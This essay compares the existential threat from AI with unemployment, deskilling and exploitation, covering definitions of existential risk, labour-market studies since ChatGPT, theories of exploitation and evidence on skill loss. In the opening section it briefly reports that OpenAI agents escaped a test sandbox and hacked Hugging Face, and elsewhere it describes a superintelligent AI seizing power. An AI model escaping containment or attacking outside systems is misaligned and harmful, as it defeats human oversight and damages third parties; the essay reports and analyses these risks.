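# The existential threat from AI compared with unemployment, deskilling, exploitation and the destruction of humanity

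## The four familiar concerns and the two meanings of "existential"

People who call advanced artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous usually have one of four harms in mind. Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines do it more cheaply or better. Deskilling happens when a person or a whole occupation loses an ability because a machine now exercises it. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, typically by gaining from their work on terms they are too weak to refuse. The destruction of humanity is the death of everyone, whether an AI system causes it in pursuit of some goal or people cause it with AI's help. Unlike the other three harms, it would leave nobody alive to put things right.

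Unemployment, deskilling and exploitation are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. A translator who spends her days correcting machine output still has a job but may be losing the ability to translate unaided. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critical survey of common stories about AI, argues that deskilling calls for a political response even though it does not change the unemployment rate. The survey also argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, objected to exploitation and not to technology as such.

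All four concerns are relevant in late 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they can replace workers, take over their skills or weaken their position in pay negotiations. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that during tests its agents had escaped an isolated software environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

Some writers reply that the more fundamental threat is the loss of human judgement and meaning, or the loss of human control over society. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on how we define "existential" and "fundamental", which are both ambiguous.

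### Existential risk covers more than extinction

Most writers on the subject start from a definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It says that an existential risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to do drastic and permanent damage to its "potential for desirable future development". The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes this alongside a shorter definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk a risk that threatens it. By potential Ord means the range of futures still open to humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he measured it by the value of the best futures that people could realistically bring about.

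Extinction is only one way humanity could lose its long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Bostrom lists extinction as one of four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity never reaches "technological maturity" (roughly, the most productive economy and the fullest control over nature that are feasible), reaches it in a dismal and irreparable form, or reaches it in good order but then permanently ruins its prospects. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which a superintelligent AI takes power, makes the future nearly worthless, and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people keep giant pandas.

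On Ord's view, the human species could also disappear without an existential catastrophe. He counts as "humanity" any new moral agents that humans give rise to, and he would accept artificial successors if they could fulfil the potential that humans have. "Existential risk" and "the destruction of humanity" are therefore not synonyms, although people use them as if they were. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes the wider definition but then treats the two terms as interchangeable, which is harmless in a review of extinction but would be confusing in almost any other context.

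In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) takes premature extinction as the benchmark for an existential catastrophe and includes any event that is about as bad. She first considers defining the term by extinction alone. "The extinction of the human species" does not work, because the species must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and because nothing that matters would be lost if humans evolved into another species as intelligent and sentient as people are now. "The premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" fixes both problems but leaves out a permanent world tyranny, or a nuclear war whose survivors farm at subsistence level ever after. In a footnote, Greaves admits some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that are not obviously about the existence of anything.

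The wide definition also relies on value judgements that many people would not share. A civilisation that levelled off slightly above the present one, and stayed there in peace until the Earth became uninhabitable, would fall under Bostrom's heading of permanent stagnation and so count as an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of enormous quantities of value, when most human beings do not share the ethics that determine what counts as value. The objection does not rule out having a word for permanent tyranny, but it does mean that calling a risk "existential" involves a judgement about what the future is for.

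Nor does the label settle which harm deserves more attention. *Beyond Existential Risk* supplies an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that chance, at the price of a more authoritarian and less diverse civilisation, worth 5% less at every future time. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for forming the government. The change in expected value is

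(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

If we assume that K₀ is 1, that a catastrophe has a value of 0 and that there is no risk of any other catastrophe, this comes to 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05), or −0.04, so the government makes things worse. A 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential risk, but it outweighs a small chance of losing everything because it is certain and permanent.

### The philosophical sense

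Long before anyone wrote about existential risk, "existential" was associated with existentialism, the movement of Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir in mid-twentieth-century France. The movement had no single doctrine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existentialism* identifies some ideas that its members largely shared: people have no essence given in advance, they make themselves through their choices, they are responsible for what they make, and they live authentically by committing themselves to projects that give their lives meaning. Something is existential in this philosophical sense if it concerns what makes a life human and worth living, which is a separate question from whether humans survive.

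*AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, a 2023 Scientific American essay from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, applies this sense to AI. It argues that people could slowly lose the capacity to judge whom to hire or who should get a loan, and calls this risk "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". Humanity would survive, but human life would be diminished. The essay also dismisses the apocalyptic scenarios, arguing that AI was far from being able to set subordinate goals and plan for them. That argument is now outdated, since agents do this kind of planning. The worry about judgement never depended on it, and if anything, more capable systems make it more tempting to hand judgement over.

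The two senses of "existential" can conflict. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that nobody in the field discusses what the word means in philosophy, and argues that the two meanings are at odds. Existential thinkers hold that people can make meaning only because they are mortal and exposed to risk. In the chapter's reading, Bostrom treats mortality as one of the problems that a posthuman existence would solve. A future in which our descendants are redesigned and no longer die might therefore fulfil humanity's potential as Bostrom understands it, while ending human existence as existential thinkers understand it.

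Debates go wrong when people switch between the two meanings of "existential", because evidence that people are losing their judgement then looks like a reply to a claim about survival, and a low probability of extinction looks like a reply to a claim about judgement. It is less clear how much of the disagreement about AI comes from this confusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and 42% of their value judgements unstated, against 9% of their factual premises. Yet optimists and pessimists about extinction, and about jobs, disagreed mainly over causes and forecasts. Definitions and values played a larger part in the debate over AI companions. The sample is a single podcast with a technical bent, but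 it gives reason to doubt that clearer vocabulary would end the disagreement. Vocabulary matters most when someone ranks different kinds of harm against each other.

Some cases may satisfy both senses. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a "slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy" and calls it a hidden existential risk. If the decline were irrevocable, and drastic for humanity as a whole, it would meet Bostrom's definition even if everyone survived. A loss of judgement that a later generation could reverse would be existential only in the philosophical sense.

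### What "more fundamental" can mean

"Fundamental" is more ambiguous than "existential". Someone who calls one harm more fundamental than another may just mean that it is worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would prevent the rest of human history.

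Or the speaker may mean that the harm is more probable. Koçak and colleagues describe critics who think talk of extinction diverts attention from more imminent risks, such as labour market disruption and misinformation. These critics can agree with Parfit about how bad extinction would be.

The claim may instead be about causes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats unemployment as a possible path to extinction. An economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming is bleak, but not yet a threat to survival. However, if autonomous corporations could sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it, humans would have nothing left to trade for their own preservation. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) generalises the pattern. She distinguishes the "decisive" risk of one overwhelming event from an "accumulative" risk,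 in which lesser social harms weaken a society's resilience until some shock causes a collapse with no recovery.

Finally, a harm may damage whatever gives other goods their value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. In this scenario, people are safe and materially comfortable, but machines do everything better, and nothing people do seems worth doing. They still have income and leisure, but no longer have the sense of purpose that made these valuable.

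An argument can establish one of these claims without establishing the others. This is clearest for causes. A cause may be mild in itself, such as a shift in who trades with whom, and its importance then comes from its effects, discounted by the chance that they never occur. Showing that displacement could lead to extinction doesn't show that it is likely to, let alone that displacement is worse than extinction, which it could hardly be. Ikigai risk raises a different difficulty. Researchers could survey people to find out whether they feel purposeless, but only an argument about what makes a life good can establish that comfort without purpose is worth little.

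### The dimensions of comparison

"Worse" can mean several things. Bostrom grades risks by scope, severity and probability. His scope ranges from a single person to all future generations, so it combines how many people a harm reaches with how long it lasts. The United Nations' guidance to companies on human rights, as reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, judges the severity of an abuse by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". The table separates these factors and adds the strength of the evidence, which concerns what people know rather than the harm itself. It applies them to mass unemployment and human extinction.

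| Dimension | What it measures | Which of the two ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Mass unemployment, on most views |
| Severity | How bad it is for those it reaches, if it happens | Extinction |
| Number affected | How many people it reaches, if it happens | Extinction |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Extinction |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it | Extinction, as the harder to undo |
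| Strength of evidence | How well observation supports the claims about it | Mass unemployment, since automation has a history and extinction has no precedent |

Combining dimensions can change the order again. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people are certain to lose their work to machines, and that the eight billion now alive face a 1% chance of extinction. Unemployment then ranks first by the expected number of people affected, with a billion against 80 million. Extinction ranks first if we also count the future people who would never live. Bostrom's most conservative figure assumes a billion people at a time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, 100,000 times the number of people who lose their work. The order therefore depends on whether we count people who do not yet exist, and Greaves notes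 that some theories of population ethics may not support counting them.

Reversibility is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Grey and Segerie place mass unemployment among catastrophes from which humanity can generally recover, and reserve "existential" for those from which it cannot. Bostrom drew the same line in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover, though it might be the end for the peoples it persecuted. Similarly, though less terribly, a machinist who loses his trade at fifty-five may not recover even if the labour market does. Reversibility is also often impossible to observe when it matters. Greaves points out that someone who watched a totalitarian regime take over the world could not be certain that it was permanent, so calling such a harm irreversible is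 a forecast.

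## Unemployment and exploitation

Employers need the workers they exploit, but no employer needs the unemployed, at least at a wage worth taking. Unemployment and exploitation are therefore an odd pair on a list of harms AI might cause, because a machine that takes over a bad job also ends whatever exploitation the job involved. The economist Joan Robinson wrote in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that the misery of being exploited by capitalists was "nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all". She was thinking of the underemployed of South-East Asia and the Caribbean.

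If Robinson was right, AI that makes people's labour unnecessary would be worse than AI that makes it cheap. Her remark is more or less an empirical claim, and there is evidence on both sides.

### Displacement and new tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When machines take over some of the tasks, firms need less labour for the same output, which is the displacement people fear. But production also becomes cheaper, so firms sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. Over time, new tasks that people do better than machines also create jobs. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

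*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimates that automation reduced demand for labour in the United States by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%, so new tasks had stopped keeping pace with automation well before AI chatbots were widely used. The paper infers both effects from shifts in labour's share of income within industries, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

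The historical record depends on a condition that full automation would remove: each time machines took over old work, there was other work that people could do better or more cheaply than any machine. If AI and robots could do every task a person can, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, new tasks would go to machines too. Some economists reply with comparative advantage: even if machines are better at everything, it pays to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. That is correct, but it guarantees only work, and the work may not pay enough to live on. Horses, for example, could still pull loads, but they came to cost more to feed than the pulling was worth. If the computing power that does an hour of bookkeeping costs $20, no employer who can buy it will pay a bookkeeper more than $20 an hour. If that price halves every year, the ceiling five years later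 is about 63 cents.

The ceiling would stop falling if computing power became scarce. It also wouldn't apply to jobs that customers want a human being to do, which may include those of priests and footballers. Nobody knows how many people such jobs could employ.

### The labour market since ChatGPT

Official figures do not suggest mass unemployment so far. The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But the rate counts only people who are looking for work, and it fell because the labour force shrank, by about 178,000 in the month and 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7% over roughly the same period. One economist quoted by Rainey still called the report "awesomely strong",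 arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. AI may be destroying some jobs while the investment boom behind it creates others in factories.

An unemployment rate can also miss people whom firms never hire. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Their estimate depends heavily on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. They also name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes.

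*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which roughly means how far language models could take over or speed up the occupation's tasks, and compares workers of the same age across the groups. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

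The gap arises because firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Those who already have jobs there are no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with tasks. Base pay has hardly changed. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no displacement across the whole economy.

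They call their results descriptive, with good reason. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed shrinks from 18% to 9%. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt educated young people. Or AI itself may have hurt them, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. They have since fallen behind by roughly 30 percentage points, of which 13 only returned them to their position in 2018 and 2019 and the other 17 took them below it. Controlling for interest rates and remote work makes little difference.

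Danish evidence points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to official records of their earnings and hours. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes the surveys, which covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Most employers had adopted chatbots, and workers reported benefits and new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out anything above 2%. The earlier version reports the same result for early-career jobs.

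Timing explains part of the disagreement. The Danish results stop around the end of 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and the American gap has widened since, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But the ADP records already showed a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers by 2024, so timing can't explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked that figure against the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The gap in the survey over the same two years was 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, which is much closer to the Danish results. The survey and payroll gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but differ in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some of the young people they no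 longer hire may be finding work at firms outside the sample.

The studies also make different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with those that did not. If every bank cut its trainee intake, whatever its own policy on chatbots, this comparison would miss it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare whole occupations, which would detect such a cut but also pick up anything else that affected office work in the same years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence on current effects inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about causes, but it is probably too cautious about what has happened to young office workers at large American firms.

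Call centres are a useful test of whether AI replaces workers, because chatbots plainly can answer customers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that worldwide headcount has so far fallen only 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of call centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call centres are still growing fast. Both findings could be true if some countries are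 gaining work that richer ones are losing, but the gains can't be general, because Revelio finds that call centres in middle-income countries as a group have stalled or declined.

### What losing a job does to people

Researchers know much more about how unemployment affects people than about how much AI contributes to it. In *Unemployment impairs mental health*, Paul and Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed them over time. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems such as depression or anxiety, against 16% of those in work. Some of that difference arises because distressed people lose jobs more easily. But in the studies that followed people over time, their mental health worsened when they lost work and improved when they found it again.

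People often don't fully recover from losing a job. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and colleagues, 2004) used a survey that followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then gradually rose, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found new jobs. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s when their employers shrank. Their death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after the loss, and some of the excess remained twenty years later. For a man who lost his job at forty, this would shorten life by 1 to 1.5 years. These men had spent years in declining industries, so a 23-year-old who fails to get a first job may fare quite differently.

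Lost income is only part of the damage unemployment does. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, in which some received paid work and others received the same sum without work. The work improved people's wellbeing far more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for no pay. This strongly supports Robinson, because people with nothing to do preferred an arrangement that would be wrong under most theories of exploitation.

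An Australian study provides evidence against her view. *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits for mental health* (Butterworth, Leach, Strazdins et al., 2011) followed about 7,000 people of working age. When unemployed people moved into good jobs, their mental health improved by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. When they moved into insecure, unfairly paid and highly demanding jobs, it fell by nearly 6 points, compared with only 1 point for people who stayed unemployed. People without work are also less unhappy once they no longer count as unemployed. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, though little else in their lives had changed.

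Robinson's remark therefore holds where being without work means being poor, idle or ashamed, and where the available job is not among the worst. A rich society could end the poverty by paying people, and the shame might fade if most people were out of work. The precedent is discouraging. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, nearly everyone lost their work together. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, who lived among the villagers, found in *Marienthal* (1933) that people with unlimited free time did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although borrowing had become free. But the villagers were also very poor and had no prospect of anything else, and a comfortable society without work has never existed.

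Unemployment also makes exploitation easier, so it is hard to treat the two as competing harms. Marx called the unemployed an industrial reserve army, whose presence holds down the wages of employed workers. The economic adviser Gene Sperling makes the same point in reverse in an essay that Irwin and Brown quote: "Tighter job markets give workers options." If AI displaces some people, those who keep their jobs have more reason to accept bad terms.

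### Two accounts of exploitation

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx measures exploitation by how the working day is divided. A worker spends part of the day producing goods worth her own wages and the rest performing surplus labour, the product of which her employer keeps. In his standard example, a twelve-hour day divides into six hours of each, so the rate of exploitation is 6/6, or 100%. Exploitation can occur even when the employer pays the full market wage, which the worker accepts because she does not own the means to work for herself. Marx's calculation relies on the labour theory of value, which most economists have abandoned. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1979 that the charge of exploitation does not depend on that theory, since workers make the product and people who did not make it take a share.

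On Marx's view, every profitable employer exploits its workers, even if it is generous, and a firm with no workers exploits nobody. This makes his view hard to use against a fully automated economy. The owners of the machines might take everything, but there would be no surplus labour for them to take.

Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), starts from individual transactions. One party exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them, even if the other consents and benefits. In an English case from 1903, for example, two ships were drifting towards each other in a storm, and the master of a tug offered to help for "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed and was far better off than he would have been without the rope, but a court later cut the payment to £200. Wertheimer takes the fair price to be roughly what a competitive market would set, because nobody in such a market can profit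 from another's particular desperation.

Wertheimer's account raises a puzzle that bears on Robinson's claim that the unemployed are more miserable than the exploited. If a deal leaves the weaker side better off, and the stronger side was free to walk away, how can exploiting someone be worse than ignoring them? Wertheimer took the puzzle seriously and did not claim to have fully solved it. One reply is that the complaint concerns how the two sides divide the gain, and someone who refuses to deal creates no gain to divide. On that reply, exploitation can be wrong even if Robinson is right.

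### Data work, algorithmic management and training data

AI companies and their contractors pay people to label the examples that models learn from, and social media companies pay people to screen out abusive material. Perrigo (2023), in a Time investigation, reported that workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour. Pay on open platforms can be as low. Hara, Adams, Milland and colleagues (2018) analysed 3.8 million tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, including time spent looking for tasks.

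Marx's account fits the Kenyan case easily, although some of the gap of $10 or more between the two rates went on offices and management rather than profit. The result is less clear on Wertheimer's account, because the labellers earned something like the local market rate. A receptionist in Nairobi was then entitled to a minimum of about $1.52 an hour, and on pay alone a competitive market might have treated the labellers no better. The unfairness is easier to find in what the work did to them. In 2024 a psychiatrist examined 144 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, severe or extremely severe in 81%. They had volunteered for the examination and used the results in their lawsuit, so the figure doesn't measure how common the disorder is among moderators generally. It does suggest that some people damaged their health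 for pay that took no account of the harm, and workers who cannot judge the danger in advance are badly placed to refuse such terms.

Algorithmic management, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, reaches many more people. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 firms for the OECD. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Much of this is ordinary scheduling software that doesn't exploit anyone. Uber's software is harder to judge. Binns, Stein, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained records of 1.5 million trips from 258 British drivers. After Uber brought in a new pricing algorithm in 2023, the drivers' average inflation-adjusted earnings fell from about £22 to £19 an hour before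 costs, while the median share of the fare that Uber kept rose from 25% to 29%. The drivers volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical.

Wertheimer's account explains ride-hailing better than it explained the Kenyan case. A competitive market protects the weak because a buyer has to offer everyone much the same price. A platform that knows what each passenger will pay and what each driver has accepted before can set prices one trip at a time, while the driver sees only the offer. Marx's account better explains warehouses, where the issue is how much work an employer can get out of an hour. The majority staff of a US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in the previous year, and linked the injuries to the pace of work. Amazon disputes the comparison.

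Neither account fits the third case, in which companies train models on books, pictures and code without asking their authors. A novelist who finished a book in 1998 performed no surplus labour for an AI company in 2023, and there was no exchange whose terms could be unfair. This is closer to taking than to underpaying, and whether it wrongs the novelist depends on what authors own, on which the law has been divided. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic was entitled to train its models on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. The company then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, but authors were paid nothing for the training itself.

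Some of them lose work as well as a fee. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examines freelancers on the platform Upwork. In the months after ChatGPT's release, those in the most affected writing jobs got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month than comparable freelancers. The model had learned from writing like theirs. A person cannot be exploited and unemployed at the same moment, but she can suffer one after the other if a company needs her work only until it has built the system that replaces it.

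### Amigud's argument about the mind

Amigud (2024), in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, places this sequence in a larger history. Slave owners owned the whole person. Industrialists found it cheaper to buy only the worker's productive hours, and his mind remained his own however badly they treated him. On Amigud's account, AI removes that limit and makes alienation the purpose of the system rather than a side effect. AI's owners extract value from whatever people think, write or draw, and then use the product against the people who made it. Amigud describes gig workers who collect public data and train models to do their own jobs, and expects brain–computer interfaces to let owners exploit private thoughts in the same way.

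The observation about training data is sound, and it covers something that Marx and Wertheimer both leave out. The claim that earlier workers kept their minds to themselves is less convincing. Advertising agencies, newspapers and research laboratories have bought people's ideas for more than a century, and under ordinary employment law an engineer's inventions often belong to the firm. Companies can now also use the ideas of people they never hired. Reading private thoughts takes hours in a brain scanner or electrodes in the skull, so that part of the argument is a forecast.

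Amigud also argues that the problem of "superfluous people" is artificial. A society that valued life above output could treat losing a job to a machine as a kind of early retirement. The German retirement study gives this some support, since a change of label made people happier. Amigud doubts that any country would shift its values this way, because a country that stopped competing would fall behind its neighbours.

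The article's assumptions about the limits of AI are out of date. It describes existing systems as task-specific and far narrower than the human mind, and treats systems that match people across many kinds of work as hypothetical. By late 2026 a single model can write software, carry out long research tasks and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Amigud also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's halting problem limit computers because they manipulate symbols without understanding them. Gödel and Turing showed that no formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic and that no program can decide whether every other program will stop. These results don't imply that a machine must do worse than a person at any work an employer would pay for. Whether the models understand what they write remains open, but a translator's client can choose the machine without settling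 that question. These problems weaken the article's reassurance that AI's effects, though harmful, are unlikely to be existential, since it rests partly on the same assumptions, but they don't weaken the argument about extraction, which if anything grows stronger as the models improve.

### Size, duration and reversibility

Measured job losses are small compared with what people fear. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and their total employment fell by only about 2%, because jobs in occupations less exposed to AI grew. Exploitation is harder to measure because people disagree about what to count. *Working Without Borders*, a 2023 World Bank report, estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do some kind of online gig work. The wide range reflects how little is known about the size of this workforce, of which data labellers are a fraction.

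How long the harm lasts depends on who is affected and when. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their remaining careers if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. Young people fare better. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated into a recession earned about 9% less at first but caught up within ten years. They did so largely by moving to better firms as the economy recovered, which may not be possible if AI has permanently removed entry-level jobs. Young workers would then also miss the years in which people learn a trade.

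Underpayment is the easiest of these harms to undo, because the money can be paid later, as it was to writers whose books were pirated. Trauma is harder to undo. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States, some of it for treatment, but treatment does not always work. A company could in principle retrain a model without a given author's books, but retraining is so expensive that no company does it merely because an author objects.

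Whether unemployment can be reversed depends on how far automation goes. Grey and Segerie count mass unemployment as recoverable, and past slumps support this view, but in each one employers eventually needed people again. If machines could do every task more cheaply, that demand would not return. People might still live well on what the machines produced if those who owned or governed the machines chose to share it, but they could not threaten to strike for their share.

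## Deskilling

Deskilling can go unnoticed because the work still gets done. The idea owes most to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which is about the deskilling of occupations rather than individuals. In Braverman's account, managers study how a skilled worker does a job, split it into simple steps, keep the planning for themselves and give the steps to lower-paid workers. A machinist who once read a drawing and decided how to cut the part ends up loading a machine that an engineer has programmed. He may still have his old skills, but the job no longer requires them or pays for them. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes a similar change among freelancers, who used to produce work for clients and increasingly check a model's output. They also tend to learn whatever keeps them employable in the short term, which leaves little time to learn anything deeply.

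An individual can also lose a skill by not using it, or never acquire it because a machine did the exercises. Medical educators have started to call the latter "never-skilling". Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that much of the debate confuses using a skill with forming one. Records of chatbot use mostly cover skilled adults getting work done, while most experiments test students, so each provides little evidence about the other group.

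The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that people learn to judge what is fair or kind much as they learn a craft, by doing it repeatedly and seeing what happens. If software selects military targets and robots look after the old, soldiers and families get less of this practice. Vallor leaves open whether technology will weaken moral skill or train it, and there is little evidence either way. In a trial of 968 people that Fan reviews, participants practised empathic communication with feedback from an AI system and improved by almost a full standard deviation, but expressing empathy well is not the same as judging well. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports interviews with recruiters, whose work is closer to Vallor's concern because choosing who deserves an interview is partly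 an ethical decision. Some junior recruiters seemed afraid to do parts of the job without AI, and some recruiters no longer thought about which tasks to hand over. Some philosophers go further and hold that losing such judgement damages human life as such.

### The delegation loop

Skill loss through disuse is usually explained as a feedback loop. For example, a tax adviser hands a task to AI because it is quicker. With less practice, her ability weakens. She becomes worse at spotting the AI's mistakes and finds the task slower and more tiresome to do herself, so she hands over more. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable even though together these decisions destroy the skill.

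Some steps of the loop have better support than others. People seem to delegate more over time. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed participants in three waves, acceptance of AI as normal for routine work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The paper also infers that participants were losing the ability to check AI's answers, but the relevant figures measure their confidence, which was low on complex problems from the start.

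The loop doesn't have to continue until the skill is gone. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding what to give to AI, describes a learner who improves with AI's help until she could do a task alone, then delegates it, loses some of the skill, and has to work through the task with help again. She might go back and forth like this for years, but only if she notices that she has become worse, which people are bad at doing.

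### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

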